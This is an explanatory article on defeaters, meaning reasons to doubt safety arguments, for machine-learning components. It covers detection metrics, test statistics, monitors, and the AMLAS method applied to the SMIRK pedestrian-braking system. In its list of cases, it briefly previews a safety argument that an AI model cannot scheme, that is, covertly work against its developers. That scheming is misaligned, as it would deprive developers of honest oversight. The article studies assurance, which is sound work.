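# Characteristic Defeaters for Safety Arguments about Machine-Learning Components

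## Safety arguments, defeaters and learned components

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, which led to recommendations that operators argue explicitly for the safety of what they run. The UK Ministry of Defence has since adopted safety cases for its own equipment. Its guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), defines them as covering safety only "for a given application in a given environment". This restriction matters because evidence that a braking system works on dry city streets gives little support to a claim about wet motorways.

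A safety case has three parts. The claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the pump stops when the pressure passes the limit". The evidence might be a record of forty tests in which the pump stopped. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, such as "if the pump stopped in forty tests, it will stop in service". In a large case, the top claim breaks down into smaller and smaller claims until each rests on evidence. Authors often leave out the reasoning that connects evidence and claims, which makes it easy to overlook.

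People who write safety cases also tend to believe already that the system is safe. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, give the example of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The inquiry found that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for thirty years, and that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) follows the computer scientist John Rushby and his co-workers in treating a deliberate search for reasons to doubt the case as one defence against this bias.

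A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning in a safety case may fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone "can safely fly in current wind conditions", for which the defeater is wind shear or turbulence higher up. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) compares a defeater to a hazard, because it threatens the argument about a system as a hazard threatens the system itself.

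### Three kinds of defeater

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) developed a defeater-based method that later work calls eliminative argumentation. Its central rule is that confidence in a claim grows only as people find reasons to doubt it and remove them. A passed test adds confidence only when someone can name the doubt it removes.

The method recognises only three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater attacks the truth of a claim with a counterexample. An undermining defeater attacks the soundness of evidence. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference, so the conclusion may be in doubt even when the evidence is sound. The division comes from argumentation theory. Prakken's *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments* separates attacks on a conclusion, a premise and an inference.

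The standard example is the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, that rebuts the claim, because penguins certainly do not fly, even though they are birds. If Tweety is really a bat, that undermines the premise. If Tweety is a chick of a species that flies, that undercuts the inference, because the premise is still true but the conclusion is uncertain.

Goodenough and colleagues work through a more realistic case, the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is that experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguity, and that logs of user trials show no errors. The experts may have looked at an outdated design (an undermining doubt) or reviewed it badly (an undercutting one). The logs may be inaccurate, which is an undermining doubt. The other three doubts about the logs are undercutting: there may have been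 too few trials, atypical users, or atypical conditions of use.

In the example, the team removes four of the six doubts. It dismisses the doubt about a bad review, for instance, because the reviewers followed accepted practice. The doubts about atypical users and atypical conditions remain. Goodenough and colleagues write the result as 4|6, which is read "four out of six" and is neither a fraction nor a probability that the claim is true. They care more about which doubts remain than about the count. This is sensible, because a count gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one.

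Bloomfield and colleagues describe three ways a team can respond to a defeater. The team can refute it by showing that it is false. If investigation sustains it, the team has to change the argument and perhaps the system too. If the remaining risk is small enough to live with, the team can instead accept the defeater as a residual doubt, leaving it unresolved and stating the risk openly in the case. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, adds an easier repair that will come up often with learned systems, which is to narrow the claim and not use the system under certain conditions. For AI models, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) argues that a case is incomplete and its top claim has no support until the team has dismissed or accepted every potential defeater.

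The obvious objection is that someone can always raise another doubt. Goodenough and colleagues accept this in principle and stop when no further doubt seems credible. Deciding when to stop therefore takes a lot of judgement. Diemert and colleagues admit that listing doubts only replaces the question of whether the evidence supports the claim with the question of whether anyone has thought of all the doubts. According to Gohar and colleagues, the search for defeaters and its documentation are still largely ad hoc. A list of doubts that came up in earlier systems of the same type helps with the search, but it cannot show that none are missing.

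### How developers make a learned component

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour developers fit to data instead of writing it out as rules. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the work into data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. To build a detector that finds pedestrians in camera images, for example, developers collect images, have people mark the pedestrians in them, and then divide the images into three sets.

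An algorithm fits the model to the training set by adjusting the model's internal numbers, step by step, to reduce a measure of its error on these images. The developers keep the validation set out of the fitting and check the model against it repeatedly during training to choose settings, such as the model's size. (In ordinary software engineering, "validation" means an independent check that the system meets its users' needs.) Because the developers choose the settings that do best on the validation set, the model's score there is probably higher than it would be on new images. For this reason there is also a test set, which a separate team ideally holds back until the end.

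Developers measure the model's performance on the test set with a metric. For a pedestrian detector, this might be recall, the share of real pedestrians that the model finds, or precision, the share of its detections that are pedestrians. If the score is too low, the developers collect more data or train the model again. If they repeat this many times with the same test set, it gradually becomes a second validation set. Once the score is good enough, they build the model into the car, where it works alongside ordinary software, and they monitor and update it.

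### Why the evidence differs from that for written software

Safety engineers do not usually give software a failure rate. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that in civil aviation, hardware gets numerical targets, while engineers assure software through a rigorous process of finding and correcting errors, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. This process needs something to check the code against. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) find in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the main functional safety standard for road vehicles is based on the same assumption, that someone has completely specified each component's behaviour and engineers can verify each refinement against its specification.

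This breaks down with a learned component. Salay and colleagues ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. They suggest the rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which would filter out some false alarms. But rules capture only part of the category, which also depends on examples. Ashmore and colleagues point out that people labelling images may disagree about whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

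Some of a learned component's behaviour can still be specified. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposes writing the strongest partial specification of behaviour possible and adding a specification for the data sets. But much of the requirement then exists only as data, so any gap in the data is also a gap in the requirements. A test set that the developers collected in the same way will have the same gap, so testing cannot reveal it.

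*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still gives the lack of specifications as the reason safety analysis of such systems is hard. It proposes a "perception contract", which lists the outputs that the model may produce for each state of the system. Engineers again use samples to check whether the real model keeps to the contract. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls the problem a "specification bottleneck" and observes that even "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone spells out the context and the assumptions.

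That leaves a score on a sample as the main evidence. It is worth being exact about what such a score measures. A trained model that has stopped learning gives the same output for the same input every time, so its failures are not random in the way that a worn part fails at random. Pai locates the chance in the inputs. Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on input $x$, and $y$ for the correct output. Let $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ be 1 if the model gets $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let $\Pr_X(x)$ be the probability of meeting $x$ in use. Then

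$$\Pr(f(x) \neq y) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x)$$

The failure probability therefore depends on both the model and the mix of inputs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 5.5% at night. On a test set with 90% day scenes, it misses 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%, and the developers can truthfully report that it finds 99%. On roads where half of the encounters happen at night, the same detector misses 3%. Even for a fixed mix, nobody can calculate the error on unseen inputs exactly, and theory gives only a bound that holds with some stated probability.

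### Five doubts that recur

Training or test data are unrepresentative when their mix of situations differs from the mix found in use. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a set of German road signs for a system that has to work in Britain. A subtler problem is that even a faithful sample may contain hardly any safety-critical situations, because these are often rare.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build and test a model and the data it receives in use. The term overlaps with "unrepresentative data", but it is most useful when the data were representative when collected and the world, the sensor or the users changed afterwards.

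Leakage happens when the training process or the model's inputs include information that would not be available in real use, which inflates test results. In a medical data set, for example, patient identifiers may have distinctive values for patients who already have the diagnosis. A model can then score well by using the identifier.

A proxy metric is a measured quantity that stands in for the safety property the argument is about. For example, recall on images is a proxy for not hitting people. Higher recall usually goes with fewer collisions, but the argument depends on this being true when someone is in danger.

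Brittleness is a large change in output caused by a small change in input that should not matter. The best-known examples are adversarial inputs, which an attacker designs so that the model misclassifies them with high confidence but a person still classifies them correctly.

### One argument and five defeaters

The argument "the detector finds 99% of pedestrians, so the braking function is safe" contains two inferences. The evidence is that the detector found 99% of the pedestrians in the test set. The first inference is that it will also find 99% of pedestrians on the road, and the second is that this detection rate makes the braking function safe.

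| Doubt | Defeater | Kind | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | Unless the test set has a smaller share of night scenes than the roads where the car drives | Undercuts the step from test set to road | Add night scenes and report their score separately |
| Distribution shift | Unless the camera, the streets or people's clothing change after the test | Undercuts the step from test set to road | Monitor the detector in service and retest after changes |
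| Leakage | Unless neighbouring frames of one video went into both the training set and the test set | Undermines the 99% score | Divide the data by journey, then train and test again |
| Proxy metric | Unless the detector finds pedestrians too late for the car to stop | Undercuts the step from detection to safe braking | Measure on a test track whether the car stops in time |
| Brittleness | Unless a slight change of light makes the detector lose a person straight ahead and the car drives on | Rebuts the claim that braking is safe | Change the system, for instance with a second sensor |

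(In the notation of Goodenough and colleagues an undermining defeater opens with "But" and the other two with "Unless". The table uses "Unless" throughout.)

A defeater's label depends on how the author has worded the evidence. In the keypad case, atypical users undercut the inference. Two years later, Goodenough gives a very similar doubt, about whether a set of tests is a random sample of real operation, as an example of undermining. The labels are consistent because the evidence in the later example includes the assertion that the sample is random. If the developers had reported 99% "on a random sample of road scenes", missing night scenes would undermine the report. Likewise, distribution shift undercuts while it is a worry about the future, and rebuts once records from the road show that the detector finds 95%.

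The proxy doubt is easy to underestimate. In an example from Pai, an aircraft has a camera that looks for No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis. The system confirms a sign only when enough images in a series of twelve contain a detection, and the safety target for missed signs is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Suppose the model misses the sign in 1% of single images and one detection in twelve is enough. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign altogether is 0.01¹², or 10⁻²⁴, which is far below the target. If they always occur together, because twelve nearly identical images all fool the model in the same way, the chance is 10⁻², which is far above it. The miss rate per image is therefore not enough to establish whether the system meets the target.

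Of the five, distribution shift is the hardest to resolve before the car is on sale, because the evidence that would resolve it does not exist yet. A team would probably have to record it as a residual doubt. Diemert and colleagues allow for this, since they treat a safety case as valid at one point in time and let it include a plan for evidence that will arrive later.

### The cases

Some of the seven cases that follow are published safety cases. For the others, the argument is a reconstruction of what someone relying on the system has to claim.

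A camera sensor that recognises objects comes first because two early lists of defeaters exist for it and can serve as a baseline. A pedestrian detector for emergency braking provides a worked-out case under AMLAS, a process and set of argument patterns for learned components that *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) also draws on. A traffic-sign recogniser isolates brittleness, since the only problem is small changes to its input. A hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, adds an example from outside driving and combines leakage, a doubtful proxy and a changing population of patients. Automated cars on public roads are included for the situations that the evidence gathered beforehand had left out. The claim that an AI model cannot help with cyberattacks is an inability claim, which infers safety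 from a lack of capability, so a low test score is the reassuring result. The claim that a model cannot scheme, that is, covertly work against its developers' intentions, comes last because outsiders reviewed the argument, and their doubts can be compared with those of the people who wrote it.

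## A camera sensor that recognises objects: two early lists of defeaters

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) sets out reusable safety arguments for the UK Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, with a driverless supply vehicle and a surveillance drone in mind. One template is for a camera sensor that uses a learned component to recognise objects. The template's top claim is "sensor has property P", where P is whatever the vehicle's safety analysis requires of the sensor, for example that it detects every red traffic light from farther away than the vehicle's stopping distance.

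The template uses evidence from development and trials for the learned part of the sensor. It leaves aside what engineers can check by ordinary means, such as whether the camera works in heat and damp. Development evidence covers the choice of algorithm, the software tools, the data and the training process. Trials range from pure simulation to test tracks and public roads. A team can stage an accident in simulation and repeat it exactly, but the images may be unrealistic. Public roads provide real images, but the team can't control or repeat what happens there. The development evidence gives the team an initial degree of belief in the sensor, which the trials then raise or lower. Bloomfield and colleagues call combining the two kinds of evidence "extremely important and technically challenging".

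They also held two workshops in 2020, at which staff of the Ministry of Defence and the laboratory looked for defeaters with experts from the United States and Germany. The June workshop covered requirements, and the July workshop covered the sensor and its monitor. The results informed all the templates. The table of defeaters for the monitor comes directly from the workshops, while the authors drew up the table for the sensor while developing its argument.

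### Eighteen doubts about the sensor

The sensor table pairs each defeater with a possible answer but does not rate the answers. The last column below adds a rating based on whether a team could finish the proposed work and then honestly strike out the defeater.

| Part of the argument | Defeater | Proposed answer | Effect on the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | Faulty test equipment | Validate the test approach and audit the tests | Removes it |
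| Trials | Faulty test process | The same | Removes it |
| Trials | Too little data from trials | Work out early how much the claim needs, then extend the trials | Reduces it |
| Trials | Unrealistic trials or simulations | Combine simulations of different realism and study the weak points | Reduces it |
| Trials | No critical situations or edge cases | Recreate faults from past incidents and look for difficult cases | Reduces it |
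| Algorithm | Unsuitable algorithm | Review it early against published results and experience | Reduces it |
| Algorithm | Unstable output | Test with slightly disturbed inputs, or let several models vote | Reduces it |
| Data | Too few data | Same as for too little data from trials | Reduces it |
| Data | Too little variety | Augment the data | Reduces it |
| Data | No validation of the data | Add checks and guidance for labelling | Removes it |
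| Data | Irrelevant features, or data unlike the real world | Justify how the team collected the data and compare distributions | Reduces it |
| Data | Distribution shift | Reassess regularly and keep collecting data | Reduces it |
| Training | Overtraining | Design tests that reveal it | Removes it |
| Training | Voting models that are too alike | Use more models, or more varied ones | Reduces it |
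| Training | Wrong balance between training and validation sets | Justify the balance and set rules for dividing data | Removes it |
| Inference | No validated way to infer the sensor's reliability | More sophisticated models and further research | Leaves it open |
| Inference | Metrics that are hard to compare and combine | Further research | Leaves it open |
| Inference | Metrics that do not measure safety | Justify the link between metric and safety | Reduces it |

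The five doubts that a team can strike out all concern whether people did a job properly. One is overtraining, where a model fits its training images so closely that it does worse on new ones. Developers can detect this by testing the model on new images, and can then retrain it.

Most of the other doubts concern the gap between the sample and the world, and work to narrow that gap has no clear stopping point. Recreating faults from past incidents covers only situations that someone has already met. Augmenting a data set usually means adding altered copies of its images, such as darker or mirrored ones. This adds the kinds of variety the developers thought of, but it cannot add a type of vehicle that nobody photographed. Regular reassessment detects distribution shift only after vehicles have driven in the changed conditions.

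The two doubts with no real answer concern the step where the team combines its evidence. A team could therefore answer every doubt about data and training and still have no accepted way to turn the results into a reliability figure for the sensor.

### The safety concerns of the Bosch engineers

A year earlier, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, listed nine "safety concerns" about deep neural networks that interpret camera images, and ten countermeasures. They worked on automated driving at Bosch, the car parts manufacturer. They define a concern as an underlying issue that may harm safety. A concern is therefore a cause of failure and not yet a doubt about a particular claim, but putting "unless" in front of it usually turns it into a defeater.

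Both lists include unrepresentative data, distribution shift, brittleness, rare critical situations and metrics that ignore safety. Willers and colleagues add leakage, the unreliable confidence values that networks give for their outputs, and the difficulty of explaining those outputs. They also list poor labelling as a separate concern, whereas the template mentions labels only as part of the response to unvalidated data.

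Leakage is the most serious omission from the template's table. The closest entry, on balance between training and validation sets, covers how much data goes into each set but not whether the sets overlap. Overlap is normal in camera data because neighbouring video frames show much the same scene and a car often drives through the same streets several times. Willers and colleagues therefore want teams to keep each video sequence within one set and to collect test data on different days and in different places. The split in Cityscapes, a public data set of street scenes, is stricter still, with each city assigned to only one set.

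Repeated use of one test set causes leakage even when the footage is separated. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) points out that even when competition organisers withhold the test set, entrants learn something about it each time they receive a score.

The template has other strengths. It includes doubts about test equipment, the realism of simulations and the inference from scores to reliability, none of which appears among the Bosch concerns. It also attaches each doubt to a part of the argument, so a reviewer can see what would fail if the doubt proved right. Willers and colleagues instead link their concerns to countermeasures, and concede that it is still an open question when a team has dealt with a concern well enough. Neither list has an entry for attackers poisoning the training data, although Bloomfield and colleagues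 mention this danger in their text.

Abrecht and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2020 list, expanded it to fourteen concerns in four groups: the open world, the data, the characteristics of the network, and its evaluation. Much of the growth comes from splitting the concern about unrepresentative data into four. A team may be unable to describe the operating domain in enough detail, fail to cover it, collect a biased sample, or use images from a different camera or from a simulator. The split is useful because the remedies differ. A team can choose the camera it collects data with, but it cannot control whether people ride electric scooters, which are missing from many older data sets.

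One new concern is that modelling choices and countermeasures can have side effects. For example, a common training objective penalises a network as much for mistaking a bus for a truck as for mistaking a person for road, and training a network to resist adversarial inputs may make it worse on ordinary images. The other new concern is that what developers intend, what they specify and what training produces may differ. Two networks can have the same test score and fail in completely different situations, so developers cannot tell from a good score which situations are dangerous.

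### Why detection scores do not measure safety

All three lists contain the doubt about metrics, and it takes some detail to see how large the problem is. An object detector draws a box around each object and attaches a confidence value to the box. Evaluators compare the detector's box $D$ with the box $G$ that a person drew. They divide the area that the boxes share by the area that they cover together:

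$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|D \cap G|}{|D \cup G|}$$

A detection usually counts as correct if the overlap is at least 0.5, or 0.7 in stricter tests. When developers accept boxes with lower confidence, the detector finds more objects but also raises more false alarms, so recall rises while precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Mean average precision is the average of these areas across classes such as cars and pedestrians. On COCO, a widely used set of labelled photographs, evaluators also average over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

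None of these steps accounts for the distance to the object, the speed of the car or the harm a collision would do. Willers and colleagues describe a car that travels at 30 km/h and fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The car needs a minute to cover that distance, so it has plenty of time to detect the person later. Failing to detect a child ten metres ahead would lower recall by the same amount, although the car would reach the child in 1.2 seconds.

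Willers and colleagues conclude that ordinary metrics make a network look less safe than it is, because they count harmless errors. It is more worrying when metrics make a network look safer than it is. Thousands of easy detections can hide a few deadly misses, and a detector's score can rise because it gets better at finding distant cars, even as it gets worse at finding people nearby. The length of a miss also matters, because tracking software can often bridge a miss in a single image but not one that lasts for a second.

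The overlap measure has a similar weakness. Bloomfield and colleagues show that a box 41% too large in both directions has an overlap of 0.5, and so does a box of the right size that is 18% out of place in both directions. The large box may make the car brake early, while the misplaced one can leave part of a person outside the area that the car avoids.

In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to make a detector's score reflect danger. They check whether the detector's box covers the object as seen from the car and whether it places the object too far away, then average the result with a standard detection score. In simulated driving, the combined score had an absolute correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.699 for mean average precision.

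Liao and colleagues also trained a driving model with an objective that gives more weight to the near side of objects. Its collision rate on a driving benchmark fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its standard detection score also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5. A team choosing by the standard score would have picked the version that collided more often.

This work still does not solve the problem of the missed child, because the safety part of the score applies only to objects that the detector found. A missed object affects only the standard part, where all misses count about equally.

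In *EPSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) weight each miss by how critical the object is, multiplied by how severe a collision with it would be. They judge criticality mainly by the time until a collision. The worst miss then counts sixteen times as much as an ordinary one, and the next worst counts four times as much. Missing a pedestrian 500 metres away has almost no effect on the score, as one would want.

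The weights can still produce odd results. Gamerdinger and colleagues estimate severity from accident statistics in which the risk rises with the pedestrian's age. At 30 km/h, their formula gives a chance of serious injury of about 17% for a child of eight and 62% for a person of eighty. The score puts every chance below 50% in its lowest severity band, so missing the child counts for less than missing the eighty-year-old. A safety-weighted score is therefore still a proxy metric, and anyone who uses one in a safety case has to justify the weights.

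### How many failure-free tests a claim needs

Suppose that a team has settled on a good definition of failure and that the sensor passes every test. How many tests does it need before it can claim a failure rate below $p$? If the sensor fails each test with probability $p$, and the tests are independent, it passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. A worse sensor is even less likely to pass them all. To make the claim with 95% confidence, the team needs this probability to be at most 0.05:

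$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For $p = 0.0001$ this gives about 30,000 tests, or about 47,000 if the sensor fails once. The 95% means that a sensor with a failure rate of exactly $p$ would pass only one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular sensor is good enough.

The same calculation applies to a whole vehicle. Bloomfield and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.7 crashes per million miles for cars in the United States in 2018. To claim a lower rate, a developer would need about 640,000 miles without a crash.

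Evidence for learned components tends to violate four assumptions behind the formula. The first is that the tests are independent. At 20 images per second, 25 minutes of video contain 30,000 images, but these are not 30,000 independent tests. Bloomfield and colleagues report results for a pedestrian tracker that missed about 24% of the individual appearances of people in video and lost 22% of the people for more than four fifths of their time in view. The tracker evidently kept missing the same people, because if misses were independent from one image to the next, hardly anyone who stayed in view for a few seconds would be lost for that much of the time.

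The tests must also have the same mix of situations as real use. In another study that Bloomfield and colleagues discuss, a traffic-light detector had an average precision of 0.85 on German images but only 0.51 on American and 0.55 on Brazilian ones, although its training data included images from all three countries.

This requirement conflicts with the advice to test rare and dangerous situations. Willers and colleagues note that when a team deliberately adds such cases, the test set no longer matches the mix found in use, so the score no longer estimates the failure rate. If the team leaves them out, it learns almost nothing about them. The sensible course is to keep two test sets, report their results separately, and use only the representative set in the formula.

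The formula also assumes that the model stays the same. Developers often retrain learned components, and strictly speaking, each new version resets the count to zero. For conventional software, engineers sometimes use statistical models of how reliability grows from version to version. Bloomfield and colleagues think carrying confidence over in this way is probably infeasible for learned components, because nobody can explain what retraining has changed.

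Finally, the team must not have used the tests to choose the model. Suppose it tries twenty versions, each with a failure rate of exactly $p$, and their results are independent. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If the team keeps a version that passed and reports only its result, that result doesn't support the claimed 95% confidence.

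### Starting from a belief: conservative Bayesian inference

The formula does not account for careful development. Bayesian inference can include it in the initial belief about the failure rate, which each test then updates. But Bayesian inference normally requires a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. No engineer can honestly supply one, because many different distributions would fit what the engineer knows, and a convenient choice could make the sensor look much better than it is.

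Conservative Bayesian inference requires the engineer to state only a limited belief, such as "the failure rate is at most $g$ with probability $\theta$". The engineer may also add a lower limit on the rate. The method then uses whichever distribution consistent with this belief gives the least confidence after the tests.

The worst case is easy to work out when the team wants to claim a failure rate of at most $p$, where $p$ is larger than $g$, and all $n$ tests pass. If the sensor is good, the worst assumption is that its rate is exactly $g$, as bad as the stated belief allows. If it is bad, the worst assumption is that its rate is only just above $p$, since such a sensor passes tests most easily. The remaining confidence in the claim is

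$$\frac{\theta(1-g)^n}{\theta(1-g)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

With $g = 0.0001$ and $p = 0.0002$, a team that starts with 90% belief in the sensor needs about 7,500 failure-free tests to reach 95% confidence, while a team that starts with 10% belief needs about 51,000. The simple formula gives 15,000 for the same claim, though its 95% has a different meaning. If the team instead claims the rate $g$ itself, no number of passed tests raises its worst-case confidence above $\theta$.

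For autonomous vehicles, Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a strong initial belief could reduce testing to a feasible level, but justifying that belief is difficult. In the sensor template it comes from development, where much of the evidence is data checks and test-set scores. If an engineer sets $\theta$ at 0.9 because of a high test score, any doubt about the score also applies to $\theta$. The team could run tens of thousands fewer tests, but it would have to make an argument about the defeaters in the table instead.

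### A simpler monitor and its own defeaters

As an example of what developers could plausibly claim in 2021, Bloomfield and colleagues mention a tracker that identifies 80% of the pedestrians who are visible for at least one second. This is far from a failure rate of 0.0001, so rather than rely on the camera alone, they propose a safety monitor, a simpler system that checks the sensor and acts when something seems wrong.

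The monitor contains three kinds of guard. An environment guard checks for conditions that the sensor cannot handle, such as bad weather or images unlike its training data. A health guard checks whether the model is working reliably, for instance by changing the input slightly and seeing whether the output changes. A behaviour guard compares inputs and outputs with fixed limits. If a guard detects a problem, recovery software can slow the vehicle, stop it or switch to another sensor. In the template's example, only the sensor uses machine learning, so engineers can check the guards and the recovery software with established methods.

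A team can support a failure rate below 1% with about 300 failure-free tests. If the sensor fails less than 1% of the time, and the monitor misses less than 1% of those failures, the vehicle is unprotected less than 0.01% of the time. For a few hundred tests of each part to replace 30,000 tests, the monitor's tests have to consist of situations in which the sensor fails, because these may also be hard for the monitor. If the team tests the two parts separately on ordinary scenes, it has to argue from the design that they will not fail together.

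The workshop participants raised the defeater that the sensor and the guard may fail together, because both may depend on GPS or perform poorly in the same situations. The proposed answers are to give the guard a different type of input, to run it on a different computer, or to estimate how strongly the failures depend on each other and allow for it. The first two can remove particular shared causes but not the general doubt, because someone still has to think of every cause that remains.

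Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of five independent sensors, each with a recall of 0.9, whose majority vote has a recall of 0.991. If all five miss the same objects, the vote is no better than a single sensor. They expect rain to cause errors that differ between sensors, which makes the errors easier to notice. An object absent from the training data is more dangerous, since all the sensors may miss it every time.

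Some failures also produce output that passes a guard's checks. When a detector misses a pedestrian, it reports a clear road, which breaks no fixed limit. Stricter guards would catch more failures, but they would also stop the vehicle more often, and the workshops listed overzealous guards as a source of unsafe behaviour.

The other main defeater is that nobody has properly validated the confidence measures some guards rely on. One method trains the network to give a confidence value with each output, and the environment guard raises the alarm when that value is low. The guard then depends on machine learning, which it was supposed to do without. Willers and colleagues warn that common types of network tend to be overconfident, and that their confidence can become arbitrarily high on inputs far from the training data, which are the inputs an environment guard is meant to catch.

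Bloomfield and colleagues report that, on a set of German traffic signs, some methods were confident and right on more than 80% of the images and confident and wrong on fewer than 0.1%. The vehicle would still have to fall back on something else for up to a fifth of the signs, and 0.1% is ten times the target of 0.01%. The two best methods separated right from wrong answers about equally well, but one needed a confidence threshold of around 0.7 and the other around 0.9. The same confidence value can therefore mean different things for different models, so the team has to find a new threshold each time it retrains the model.

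The proposed answer to this defeater is an independent review of the confidence measures. The review reduces the doubt, but reviewers can check the measures only on existing images, and the guard has to work on images unlike any of them.

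## A pedestrian detector for emergency braking, assured with AMLAS

A team with a list of doubts about camera sensors must still decide when to look for each one and what evidence would answer it. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, divides this work into six stages. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) set out the first version, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revised it, mainly in the last stage. The 2025 paper lists ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, among the industry guidance that AMLAS has supported.

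SMIRK is an automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* with its code, data and a complete AMLAS safety case, and warned that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at York lists SMIRK as one of three examples of the method's use on its web page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

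SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time until the car would hit them. When this falls below four seconds, the system passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5, a widely used neural network for detecting objects. If the network detects a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the detection resembles the training images, and a few simple rules check that it is physically plausible (for instance, that the pedestrian is not in mid-air). If all the checks pass, the car brakes at full power. The safety case covers the camera part, meaning the two networks and the software around them.

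### Six stages and where doubts attach

| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the car's designers gave it | Descriptions of the car, the component and the operating domain | Unless the hazard analysis overlooked a way for the detector to cause harm |
| 2. Requirements | The targets for the model capture those safety requirements | Expert review or simulation | Unless a detector can reach the targets and still miss people in danger |
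| 3. Data | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | Justified data requirements, a log of how the team made the data, and validation results | Unless the mix of scenes differs from the mix on the road |
| 4. Learning | The team developed the model properly, and it meets the targets on internal test data | Development log and internal test results | Unless the team chose settings that suit only the images it had |
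| 5. Verification | The model meets the targets on data that its developers never saw | Independent test results, sometimes with a mathematical proof | Unless the independent data share the blind spots of the training data |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the car | Platform checks, integration tests and a log of assumptions | Unless the hardware or the surroundings differ from what the team assumed |

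The claims and evidence in this table, but not the defeaters, come from Paterson and colleagues. None of the eighteen activities in the journal version of AMLAS is a search for defeaters.

The method deals with doubt mainly through confidence arguments. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues developed these in a forerunner of AMLAS, described in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. The team marks each place where the safety argument relies on an item such as a data set, and argues separately that the item has the right properties. In one of the paper's examples, people pushing bicycles had caused earlier failures, so the team requires enough training images of such people and cites an analysis of the data as evidence.

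The doubt behind this requirement, "unless people with bicycles are too rare in the images", remains implicit. That is harmless when the team already had the doubt in mind, but if a doubt occurred to nobody, a reviewer who checks each claim against its evidence will not notice that anything is missing. The verification stage comes closest to a deliberate search for such doubts, because Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect verification data to look for realistic ways the model could fail.

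### From hazards to targets

Borg and colleagues began with a workshop that identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which would probably be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. This can be fatal too, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

AMLAS explicitly assumes that the hazards have already been identified, because hazard analysis belongs to the safety case for the whole vehicle. This assumption can be wrong. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that classified the tissue correctly but marked too little of it on the tissue map, a hazard the designers had not identified until deployment revealed it.

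In the second stage the team turns the hazards into targets that it can measure on a model. SMIRK's main targets are:

- Within 80 metres, identify pedestrians with an accuracy of 93% and place them within 50 centimetres of their true position.
- Within 50 metres, miss at most 7% of pedestrians.
- Within 80 metres, produce at most 0.1 false positives per 100 images.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, miss a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once.
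- Process at least ten images per second.

The component must also recognise upright pedestrians of any size, appearance or pose, but these robustness requirements contain no numbers. People sitting or lying on the road are outside SMIRK's scope.

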